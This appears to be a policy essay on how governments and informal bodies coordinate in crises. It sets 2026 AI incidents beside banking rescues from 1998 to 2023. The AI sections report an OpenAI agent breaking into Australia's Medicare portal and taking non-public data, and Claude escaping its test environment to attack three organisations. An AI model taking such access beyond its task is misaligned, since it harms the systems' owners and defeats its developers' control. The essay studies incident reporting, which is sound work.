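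Governments responded separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave the company five days to stop. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal.

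No state had a duty to tell other states about the Grok incident, and such a duty would hardly have mattered. The facts were public, and governments still did not act together, even on a subject as widely condemned as sexual images of children. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours. It also proposes binding notification agreements under which a regulator who receives a warning must take whatever action domestic law allows. In the Grok case, the duty to respond would have helped more than the data.

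According to the article, channels for a rapid joint response exist only for harms that fall into an established category, such as cybercrime. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, keep a contact network open around the clock.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November give an unusually full record of what happened next. The dates below come mostly from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

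| Date in Australia | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness is real | 4 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 4 |

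The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. The company found the breach while reviewing old agent activity, and it began that review only because of a separate incident in July.

OpenAI then held the information for about another month. It later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a compilation of press reports. In an emergency, a rough warning today is usually more useful than a complete one next month, though the wish to wait is understandable because an early report may be wrong.

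The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and staff checked it once a day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and called how it gave notice unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He had reason to complain, but his own government caused part of the delay.

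An informal meeting did not help. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles said Altman did not bring the matter up, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Altman may not have known about it, but in a crisis the government would still not have been told.

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report any of this. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and nobody was hurt, so most of the triggers in SB 53 didn't apply. The law's one trigger without a harm requirement concerns models that deceive their developers, which doesn't obviously describe this break-in. Even if that trigger had applied, the report would have gone to California. But there is a good case for immediate escalation under Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, because the developer had lost control of its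 agent.

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. A 24-hour reporting deadline, starting when OpenAI recorded the breach, would have cut that to about 64 days.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. It also promised money for cyber defence and a local response taskforce. A few days later it disclosed another intrusion into an Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). The Australian government set up its own taskforce, which is considering whether a crime took place. The government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it may introduce in 2027.

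### Agents that left their test environments

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, prompted OpenAI's review. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases the public record begins with the company's own announcement, which could inform every government at once, but each company chose what to include.

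The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over OpenAI and Anthropic on 2 August and sent both companies requests for information in October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a summary of that reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It has the strongest powers over frontier AI of any regulator outside the companies' home country, yet about three months after OpenAI's disclosure it still had to ask whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

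Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

It isn't clear that the companies had any duty to report. Constantin (2026) noted in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act doesn't apply, the two-day and five-day reporting deadlines in the code of practice probably don't cover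 an agent that escapes during testing, which would be a large gap.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies tell them. Tomer Simon, a researcher at Microsoft Security, had to rely on published investigations when he studied two of OpenAI's agent incidents in *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026). He writes that he did not have the agents' full records, and that much of what he knew about the larger incident had reached him "already selected, summarized, and in places redacted by others". A foreign government that relies on a company's disclosure is in much the same position unless it has the power to demand more.

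### What a treaty duty would change

A treaty binds states, but in the Medicare and test-environment cases a company had the facts first. Suppose a treaty had obliged the United States to warn Australia within 24 hours of learning about the Medicare breach. If OpenAI hadn't told the US government, the United States would have had nothing to pass on and would not have violated the treaty. The alert channel that the American and Chinese governments are developing has the same limit, because the two governments can share only what they know.

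A treaty could get around this by making each member pass a law requiring its companies to report. To cover the incidents of 2026, that law would have to apply to internal testing and require reports before harm was confirmed. It might have eliminated most of the month that OpenAI spent preparing its account. It would not have shortened the first 54 days unless it also made companies search their logs for such incidents, a much more intrusive duty that is harder for outsiders to check.

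The nine-day delay inside the Australian government is the easiest failure in the Medicare case to fix. Each country needs a desk staffed at all hours, and companies and foreign governments need its phone number. A treaty could require this, but agencies could also just exchange contact details.

A badly designed reporting duty could slow warnings down. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, but if a treaty led companies to report only to their own government, every warning would pass through one more office. That office might keep a software flaw secret so that its country's intelligence agencies could use it. A safer rule would have companies notify the victim and their own government at the same time. Then no single government could suppress the warning, and each would know the other had received it.

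A treaty duty to report incidents matters most when the home government knows about an incident and would rather say nothing. Staying silent would then breach a treaty, which does a government more harm than breaking an informal promise, though the difference may be too small to change its decision in a crisis.

Countries such as Australia have few if any frontier developers, so under a treaty duty to warn other governments they would mostly receive warnings. The United States would mostly send them, and would get little in return except from China and a few other countries with their own developers. Reciprocity, which holds many agreements together, would therefore be weak.

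The European Commission can question OpenAI and Anthropic directly and threaten fines, without asking Washington, because both companies sell in Europe. Any country with a market that the companies don't want to lose could try the same, and an Australian law might do so. This puts the duty on the company, which knows the facts, while a promise between states doesn't do that by itself. It works less well for small countries, whose markets a company might be willing to leave, and it gives a government no power over a foreign developer that doesn't sell in its country.

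## How fast informal bodies act

Once a warning has reached other governments, officials still have to agree on what to do. The best-known case of quick agreement is the banking crisis of autumn 2008. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, banks in many countries stopped lending to one another because nobody knew which would fail next. Central banks and finance ministries responded with a series of joint measures, and they agreed most of these through groups with no legal force.

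| Date in 2008 | Joint action | Days since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opens dollar swap lines with Britain, Japan and Canada | 3 |
| 29 September | The Fed raises the limit on all its lines together from $290 billion to $620 billion | 14 |
| 8 October | Six central banks cut interest rates together | 23 |
| 10 October | The G7 publishes a five-point plan | 25 |
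| 13 October | The Fed removes the limits on its main lines | 28 |
| 14–15 November | G20 leaders hold their first summit | 60 |

On 8 October, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland jointly announced that they were cutting rates, most of them by half a percentage point. The Fed's rate-setting committee had approved its cut on a conference call the day before. Japan's central bank, whose rate was only 0.5 per cent, declared its support but did not cut. China's central bank cut its rates the same day without joining the announcement.

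Two days later the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington, where they were already gathered for the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. In a one-page plan, they promised to keep systemically important banks from failing, to get credit and money markets moving, to let banks raise capital from governments as well as investors, to make deposit insurance strong enough to reassure savers, and to restart the market for mortgage securities. The plan included no sums or deadlines, and each government decided for itself how to carry it out.

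The G20 leaders were slower. The White House announced their summit on 22 October, and they met about three and a half weeks later, when the emergency measures were already a month old. They agreed on principles for reforming financial rules and gave their finance ministers a list of tasks, the most urgent due by 31 March 2009. The summit probably did more to shape later rules than to stop the panic.

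### How a swap line works

Before 2008, many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American mortgage securities. They had to borrow again each time a loan came due, and in the panic nobody would lend to them. The European Central Bank (ECB) could lend them as many euros as they liked, but it could not create dollars. The Fed could, and a swap line let the ECB borrow them. Suppose the ECB wants $10 billion for a week, at a time when one euro buys $1.25:

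1. The Fed gives the ECB $10 billion and receives €8 billion in exchange, at that day's market rate.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, which pledge securities as collateral.
3. After a week the banks repay the ECB with interest.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion to the Fed with interest, and the Fed returns the same €8 billion. At an annual rate of 2 per cent, the week's interest is about $3.9 million.

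The two central banks fix both amounts at the start, so the Fed loses nothing if the euro falls during the week. The Fed does not have to judge whether a bank in Frankfurt or Paris is sound, because the ECB picks the borrowers and takes the loss if one defaults. The Fed therefore had to trust only a few central banks it had dealt with for decades, instead of examining hundreds of foreign banks during a panic.

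Foreign central banks' borrowing from the Fed peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008, roughly a quarter of the Fed's total assets. The main swap lines were already in place when the pandemic set off another rush for dollars in March 2020. The Fed and its five main partners made borrowing cheaper on Sunday 15 March, and four days later the Fed added temporary lines for nine more central banks. Foreign central banks had drawn about $200 billion by 25 March, and drawings peaked at roughly $449 billion in late May.

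The main swap lines were ready in 2020 because the central banks had made them standing arrangements in 2013. The Fed had set up the 2008 lines as temporary measures and let them lapse on 1 February 2010. Fourteen weeks later the Greek debt crisis led it to reopen several of them, and it then had to keep extending the expiry date. In October 2013 the Fed and the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland removed the end date from their lines. Any of the six can now lend its currency to any other without first negotiating an agreement.

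Each of these arrangements is a contract between two central banks, with terms for price, length and repayment. They are not treaties, but they are not purely informal. The quickest part of the response to the 2008 crisis depended on written, binding terms that the central banks could agree on without their foreign ministries or parliaments.

The Fed also chose which central banks received swap lines. By the end of October 2008 it had lines with 14, including those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. China, India and Russia had none, and the Fed did not add them in 2020. China hardly needed one in 2008, since it held about $1.9 trillion in foreign reserves. That December it began building its own network with a renminbi line for South Korea. Iceland, Hungary and Ukraine had neither a Fed line nor enough reserves, so they turned to the IMF, a treaty body. The IMF approved loans to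 all three by 19 November, so at least in this crisis the treaty body was not much slower than the informal ones.

### What made the speed possible

Each participant in October 2008 already had the legal power and money it needed at home. Central banks set their own interest rates, and American law let the Fed trade currencies with foreign central banks without asking Congress. The officials on the calls only had to agree when to act and in which direction.

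Governments that lacked the necessary powers acted more slowly. On 20 September the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, and it became law only on 3 October, 13 days after the request. A week later, the G7 promised that banks could raise capital from public sources. If the bill had not yet passed, the United States could have made the same promise but would have had no money to carry it out.

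Chatham House attributes the success of the 2008 response to four simultaneous conditions. All the major economies were suffering similar harm, the institutions already existed, experts understood how the panic spread, and emergency powers let a few officials decide without the usual vetoes. An AI crisis might meet one or two of these. If an AI agent damages hospitals in one country and the company that runs it is in another, the two countries are not harmed equally, and the cause may be unclear in the first hours. The fourth condition looks hardest to meet because AI officials have so few powers at home. Without emergency powers, officials on an overnight call could agree on a joint statement at most.

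### The FSB and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the Financial Stability Board had to deal with a frontier model as a possible threat to the financial system for the first time. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited who could use it.

| Date in 2026 | What the FSB did | Days since first discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Representatives discuss Mythos in Washington | 0 |
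| 1 June | Members discuss frontier AI at the plenary in London | 47 |
| 10 June | Publishes draft AI practices for financial firms | 56 |
| 31 August | Publishes its chair's warning to G20 finance ministers | 138 |
| 15 October | Publishes the final AI practices | 183 |
| 16–17 November | Members discuss further AI work at the plenary in Basel | 215 |

Officials first discussed the model soon after Anthropic unveiled it. As in October 2008, it helped that they were already in Washington, this time for the IMF and World Bank spring meetings. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that the FSB was collecting what its members knew about Mythos to share more widely with regulators and central bankers. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the aim was "that everybody is working with the right information".

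Some members had more information to share than others. Officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos. The FSB could pass on what an American regulator or bank had learned, but it couldn't let a Brazilian or Indian supervisor test the model for itself. The Fed had dollars to lend its partners in 2008, but in 2026 the model belonged to Anthropic, which is not a member of the FSB.

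The FSB's (2026) public summary of its June plenary contains two sentences on frontier AI. Members thought such models might sharply increase cyber risk, and they warned that repairing software in a hurry could add to the problem. This is sensible advice, but a bank's security team would already have known it.

The FSB issued the draft guidance nine days later, but not in response to Mythos. Before the April discussion, the FSB (2026) had listed AI in its work programme for the year, and the United States, as that year's chair of the G20, had requested the report. When it opened the consultation, the FSB (2026) said that it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some of them would help.

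The draft, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contains 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four cover how a firm's leaders govern its use of AI, and six cover managing an AI system's risks from design to daily use. The last two, on cyber security and dependence on outside suppliers, are the closest to the danger that Mythos posed. Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who chairs the committee responsible, said members had worked on an "accelerated timeframe", but the FSB took comments for six weeks and published the final version 127 days after the draft. The practices are not binding, but Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, expect them to influence how supervisors treat banks.

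Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, addressed frontier models more directly in his letter to the G20 finance ministers. He called their effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern and asked governments to make safe release and deployment a priority, according to the FSB's press release (2026). He also warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop and release such models, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reported. The FSB itself promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

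That mandate covers the financial system. FSB members can tell a bank to repair its software or to practise rebuilding its systems from scratch, and some took similar steps. The ECB, which supervises the largest euro-area banks, told banks to submit plans by 31 October for handling the threat from new AI models. But the FSB could not have ordered Anthropic to hold Mythos back for another six months, or to give foreign banks access to it, even if every member had agreed in April that the company should. The FSB's decisions are not binding, and most of the people at its meetings have no authority over AI companies at home, so the decision on release stayed with Anthropic.

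By November, seven months after the first discussion, the FSB had not yet decided whether its guidance needed changing for the kind of model that had worried it in April. Bailey had written to the ministers again before their October meeting, and *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. At the November plenary, members discussed more work on keeping systems running, on AI and fraud, and on whether to update earlier FSB documents for the latest models, according to the Japanese news report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They expect to publish a work programme early in 2027.

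Macklem said in April that there was "no immediate crisis", and nobody had asked the FSB for emergency action. Its pace on guidance in a calm period is therefore weak evidence of how it would act if an AI agent were emptying bank accounts. The FSB is also unsure, and in February it began a review of how it prepares for crises, under the former ECB supervisor Andrea Enria. At the November plenary, according to 日本時事新聞, members agreed to strengthen coordination at every stage of a crisis, and they will next assess whether the FSB's working methods and structure are suited to that.

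### Whether the fast cases are typical

The central banks' joint rate cut in October 2008 came 14 months after the trouble in dollar lending began. That trouble started on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. The Fed opened its first swap lines, with the euro area and Switzerland, 125 days later. The October 2008 coordination is famous partly because it worked, and it is an obvious example of informal bodies acting quickly, but it looks less impressive when timed from August 2007.

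Informal coordination also failed in the same weeks that it succeeded. On 30 September 2008 Ireland guaranteed the debts of its main banks without first agreeing this with its neighbours, which gave savers in other countries a reason to move their money there. The leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Italy met in Paris on 4 October but could not agree on a common rescue fund. The next day the German government promised to protect its own savers. But on 12 October euro-area leaders agreed on a common approach, with each state paying for its own banks.

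Chatham House chose its case studies for their variety, which makes them a somewhat fairer sample. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Companies and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information informally and quickly, yet some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher did more than any meeting when he stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. In the COVID-19 pandemic the World Health Organization, a treaty body, issued warnings and plans, but governments mostly acted separately. They also failed to respond jointly to the Grok images, even though the facts were public.

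Chatham House drew its four conditions from only three cases, after the outcomes were known. A stricter check is to look at every occasion on which one group needed a particular tool. For the dollar lines, the main occasions were 2007, 2008, 2010, 2020 and the failure of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse in March 2023. In 2007 the central banks took four months to act. In 2010 they reopened the lines over a weekend, in 2020 they lowered the price within about a week of the worst selling, and in 2023 they moved from weekly to daily lending on the same Sunday that Credit Suisse agreed to be taken over. Their speed after 2007 therefore does not look like luck or selective memory, but they had practice and an arrangement they had already designed and used. Governments have no such arrangement for frontier AI, so their speed in a first AI crisis is likely to be closer to that of 2007.

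## What informal bodies do when losses must be shared

The central banks that opened swap lines in 2008 expected to get their money back, and they did. Agreement is harder when some of the money is already lost and the parties must decide who bears the loss. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, tried to arrange such an agreement twice. In September 1998 it brought private banks together to rescue a failing hedge fund, and they agreed within two days. In September 2008 it used the same method for Lehman Brothers, but Lehman went bankrupt.

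### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. It bet, mostly with borrowed money, that price gaps between similar securities would narrow. In August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. That month Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying its debts, investors worldwide moved into safer assets, and the gaps widened instead. By late September the fund had lost almost 90 per cent of its capital, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

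Several regulators had some information about the fund before then. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities firms, heard in August that the fund was in trouble, and the futures regulator had a report showing how heavily the fund borrowed. The GAO found that none of them thought its information important enough to share with the others.

In testimony to Congress, *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998), the New York Fed's president said that officials visited the fund's offices on Sunday 20 September and found that its positions were much larger than other firms had imagined. If the fund defaulted, more than 75 firms that had traded with it would rush to sell at the same time. McDonough thought some of them might lose several billion dollars, but he worried more that the selling would hurt investors with no link to the fund and stop some markets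 from working for a day or longer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September, early morning | Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan meet at the New York Fed; the Swiss bank UBS joins them later |
| 22 September, 8.30 pm | 13 firms discuss a joint rescue |
| 23 September, about 10 am | An investor group led by Warren Buffett offers to buy the fund, and the joint talks stop |
| 23 September, 12.30 pm | The offer expires without a deal |
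| 23 September, about 6 pm | 14 firms agree to invest $3.625 billion |

Eleven of the firms put in $300 million each, and three put in less. Two others refused, including Bear Stearns, which processed the fund's trades. The 14 firms received 90 per cent of the fund and took control of it. They left the old owners 10 per cent, partly so that the managers would stay and help sell the positions. The fund had repaid its rescuers by the end of 1999, according to *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, a short history by Fleming and Liu on a Federal Reserve website.

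The firms that paid had the most to lose. According to the government's inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), it was in their interest to find a solution that cost less than a default. But each firm would have done better still if only the others had paid.

A made-up example shows how many firms can refuse to contribute before a rescue fails. Suppose a default would have cost each of the 16 firms in the final talks $350 million, and each treated its contribution as money lost. Split 16 ways, the $3.6 billion rescue costs each firm $225 million, which is less than a default would. The share rises to about $257 million after two refusals and $327 million after five, so contributing is still worthwhile. A sixth refusal would raise it to $360 million, and every remaining firm would then prefer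 to let the fund fail. The real firms could have tolerated more refusals because they were buying a stake in the fund, but enough refusals would still have ended the deal. Having everyone in one building made it easier to see how many had refused.

Greenspan (1998), testifying as chairman of the Federal Reserve in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, said that the New York Fed had only provided its "good offices". He compared the meeting with one in 1907, when the banker J. P. Morgan gathered his rivals in his library to stop a panic. McDonough likewise said that nobody at the Fed had pressured anyone or committed any public money. Both men were defending the rescue before Congress, and some firms may have found it hard to refuse a central bank even without pressure. Greenspan also conceded that even this limited official help might encourage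 other funds to take more risk.

### Lehman Brothers

The New York Fed deliberately copied the 1998 meeting. In March 2008 it had lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy the failing bank Bear Stearns, and this time it wanted Wall Street to expect a rescue like LTCM's instead. Its general counsel, Thomas Baxter, gave this explanation to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, according to the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

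New York Fed staff drafted the plan on 10 September. They would give the banks at most two hours' notice, to prevent leaks, and a deadline of Sunday night, when Asian markets opened. They would also decide how much the Fed might lend, without telling the banks. On the Friday evening, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told 12 chief executives at the New York Fed, "Not one penny will come from the Government." The head of the SEC later said that most of them probably took this for a bargaining position. They had some reason to. Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, later told Valukas that the government would have lent money to a willing buyer.

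The likely buyer was the British bank Barclays, which wanted all of Lehman except its commercial property. Lehman valued that property at $40 billion, but the other banks' experts valued it at about $25 billion. The banks would have to cover the gap of about $15 billion, at roughly $1 billion each, according to CNN's *Lehman's books get scrubbed*. Some complained that they would be paying to help a competitor buy Lehman cheaply, but by the end of the weekend the banks had agreed to provide at least $20 billion.

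The FCIC's *September 2008* reports that the banks failed to agree on a rescue of Lehman. But in the same chapter, Lehman's lawyer recalls Paulson and his colleagues telling him on the Sunday that they had the banks' support and that the British government was the obstacle. The private part of the negotiation seems to have worked about as well as it had in 1998.

Barclays' takeover of Lehman failed over a guarantee. The takeover would take weeks to complete, and other firms would keep trading with Lehman in the meantime only if someone promised to honour its trades. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to do this, as JPMorgan had for Bear Stearns. Under British rules Barclays needed its shareholders' consent first, and it couldn't hold a vote by Sunday night. Its chief executive saw the problem on Saturday evening, when he emailed a colleague that they had hit "a big obstacle" (Varley, *Long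 island*, 2008).

| Party | Risk in agreeing | Risk in refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street banks | About $1 billion or more each, to help a competitor | Unknown losses in a panic |
| Barclays | Possibly unlimited claims on Lehman's trades | Losing the chance to buy a large American business |
| British government | Having to rescue Barclays if the deal went wrong | Damage in London if Lehman failed |
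| US government | Tens of billions of dollars, if it gave the guarantee itself | Damage at home if Lehman failed |

Geithner pleaded with Callum McCarthy, head of Britain's Financial Services Authority, to waive the vote. McCarthy wanted the New York Fed to give the guarantee instead. Paulson ruled that out, and Baxter said that the New York Fed could lend against security but had no power to issue a guarantee. According to the FCIC, the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, admitted two years later that he had vetoed the purchase. He said that if he had approved it and Lehman had collapsed the following week, British taxpayers would have had to pay for an American bank.

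His decision was reasonable for someone who answered to British voters, and the American refusal was reasonable in the same way. The $20 billion was a fixed sum that 12 banks could divide, but nobody knew how large the claims under the guarantee might be, and the two governments had no way to divide them over a weekend.

Better preparation might have helped. New York Fed staff had listed shareholder approval and the consent of foreign regulators as open issues on 10 September. Geithner told McCarthy on the 11th that he would bring the banks together, but the British authority said it first heard about the guarantee on the Saturday night. The New York Fed learned that Lehman's London business got all its cash from the parent company in New York only when the bankruptcy cut off that cash. These officials spoke often and trusted one another, yet there were serious gaps in what they knew. Closing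 those gaps would still have left them to resolve the dispute over the guarantee.

### The European memorandum and Fortis

European governments had anticipated this problem. In June 2008 the European Union's finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors signed a memorandum on cross-border banking crises. They agreed to look for the solution with the lowest total cost for all the countries involved. If public money was necessary, they would share the cost on fair and balanced criteria, taking into account the damage in each country and which country's supervisors had been responsible. The memorandum was not legally binding and contained no formula for dividing the cost.

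Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch bank and insurer, tested the memorandum less than four months later. It had spent about €24 billion on its part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007, just before markets fell, and by late September 2008 its customers and lenders were withdrawing their money. Ministers from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg met in Brussels on Sunday 28 September with the president of the European Central Bank. The three governments agreed to put in €11.2 billion, each paying for the part of the bank in its own country: €4.7 billion from Belgium, €4 billion from the Netherlands and €2.5 billion from Luxembourg.

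This joint rescue lasted five days. The withdrawals continued, and the Dutch government never paid its €4 billion. On 3 October it bought the Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion, leaving Belgium with most of the rest. Belgium then agreed to sell three-quarters of the remaining bank to the French bank BNP Paribas. Fortis shareholders went to court, and in December the Brussels Court of Appeal suspended the sale. The Belgian government resigned that month over allegations that it had tried to influence the judges. The sale went through in May 2009.

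The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together on Fortis for years. A Basel Committee working group found in 2010 that they had nevertheless judged the bank's condition and the urgency differently, and that governments ended up with a solution along national lines. Depositors kept their money and both halves of the bank stayed open, so the break-up protected financial stability reasonably well, but it did not come from the joint search for the lowest total cost that the memorandum envisaged.

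In the same fortnight, Belgium and Luxembourg did share a burden with France, over the bank Dexia. The three governments guaranteed its borrowing, with Belgium covering 60.5 per cent, France 36.5 per cent and Luxembourg 3 per cent, roughly in line with who owned the bank. The memorandum applied equally to Fortis and Dexia, so it can't explain why they ended differently. One likely reason is that Dexia's ownership gave the governments a ready-made way to divide the cost. Another is that the Dutch government could take over a valuable, separate business from Fortis.

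### Landsbanki

The Icelandic bank Landsbanki offered online savings accounts in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. Because it used branches, Iceland's deposit insurance fund was responsible for about the first €20,887 of each account. About 300,000 people in Britain and more than 100,000 in the Netherlands had deposited money. When the bank failed in October 2008, the Icelandic government moved domestic accounts into a new bank and left the foreign ones in the failed bank.

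On 7 October 2008, Britain's chancellor, Alistair Darling, spoke to Iceland's finance minister by telephone and concluded that Iceland did not intend to pay. The next day, without anyone having called a meeting, Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under a 2001 anti-terrorism law. It kept them frozen until June 2009.

Britain and the Netherlands repaid most of the savers themselves and asked Iceland for about €4 billion, or roughly €12,000 per resident. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in referendums in March 2010 and April 2011. The authority that enforces European single-market rules in Iceland then took the government to the EFTA Court, which hears such cases for Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The court ruled in Iceland's favour in January 2013, more than four years after the freeze. It found that the law required Iceland to set up an insurance fund, but did not require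 the state to pay when a crisis of that size overwhelmed the fund.

Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands had all accepted the same binding rules on deposit insurance, but those rules did not cover the question that mattered in 2008. A court could answer it only long after savers needed their money. By then Britain and the Netherlands were already recovering their money from Landsbanki's remaining assets, and the repayments ended in 2016.

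### The Vienna Initiative

In early 2009 western European banks owned most of the banking systems of central and eastern Europe. Many were short of cash at home and tempted to withdraw money from their eastern subsidiaries. If they all did, the local economies would collapse and the subsidiaries would lose much of their value, so the banks as a group were better off leaving their money in. But a bank that did so while the others withdrew would lose the most.

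In January 2009 the Austrian finance ministry hosted talks in Vienna between the largest of these banks, the governments and supervisors of their home countries, the eastern governments, and several international organisations. These included the IMF, the European Commission and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a development bank owned mainly by governments. All the parties contributed something:

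- The parent banks promised to keep their lending to a country at about its existing level and to provide their subsidiaries with enough capital.
- The home governments allowed banks that received state aid to use it abroad.
- The eastern governments accepted the economic conditions attached to IMF and EU loans.
- The EBRD, the World Bank and the European Investment Bank pledged €24.5 billion to support banks and lending in the region.

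The banks made their promises in letters that were not legally binding, one country at a time. The letters covered Romania, Serbia, Hungary, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Latvia. Nine parent banks signed for Romania in March 2009, when the country was negotiating loans of about €20 billion from the IMF, the EU and others.

Ralph De Haas, an economist at the EBRD, and his co-authors tested the effect in *Taming the herd?* (2015), using data on 1,294 banks in the region. Nearly all types of bank cut lending growth sharply in the crisis, but foreign banks in the Vienna Initiative were steadier lenders than foreign banks outside it. De Haas and his co-authors also looked for signs that banks had kept their promises in some countries by withdrawing from others, and found none. This is fairly good evidence, but the banks that signed may have been the ones that most wanted to stay anyway, and De Haas's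 employer had helped to organise the initiative.

Treaties had created the organisations that funded the Vienna Initiative, which is sometimes cited as an argument for informal coordination. The IMF could also refuse to lend if the banks left, because its loans would then only have paid for their withdrawal. So although the banks' promises were non-binding, breaking them could have consequences.

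### Credit Suisse

After 2008 the FSB designed a better procedure for large banks. Each one now has a crisis management group, in which regulators from its home country and main foreign markets plan for its failure. The plan usually centers on a "bail-in", in which shareholders lose everything, the authorities turn certain bonds into new shares, and the bank reopens with those bondholders as its owners. Regulators had never used a bail-in on one of the world's largest banks when Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest, got into trouble in 2022.

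The fullest account of what followed is the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, began intensive meetings of the group in the summer of 2022. In October, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The group brought in the SEC and New York State's bank regulator in November, after a delay because the SEC's commissioners had to approve the terms themselves. FINMA had the bank valued that month and again in March 2023, worked through legal problems with the American and British authorities, and cut the time needed to carry out a bail-in from as much as ten days to five.

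The second run on Credit Suisse began on 15 March 2023. On the morning of Saturday 18 March, members received nearly final documents, and the foreign regulators said they were ready. A bail-in would have left the bank with capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what banks normally hold. The next day, the Swiss government instead backed a takeover by UBS, the country's largest bank.

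| Party | Under the planned bail-in | Under the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (about 16 billion francs) | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of other bail-in bonds | Become owners of the bank | Lose nothing |
| UBS | Not involved | Bears the first 5 billion francs of losses on certain assets |
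| Swiss state | Guarantees up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans | Gives the same guarantee and covers up to 9 billion francs of further losses |

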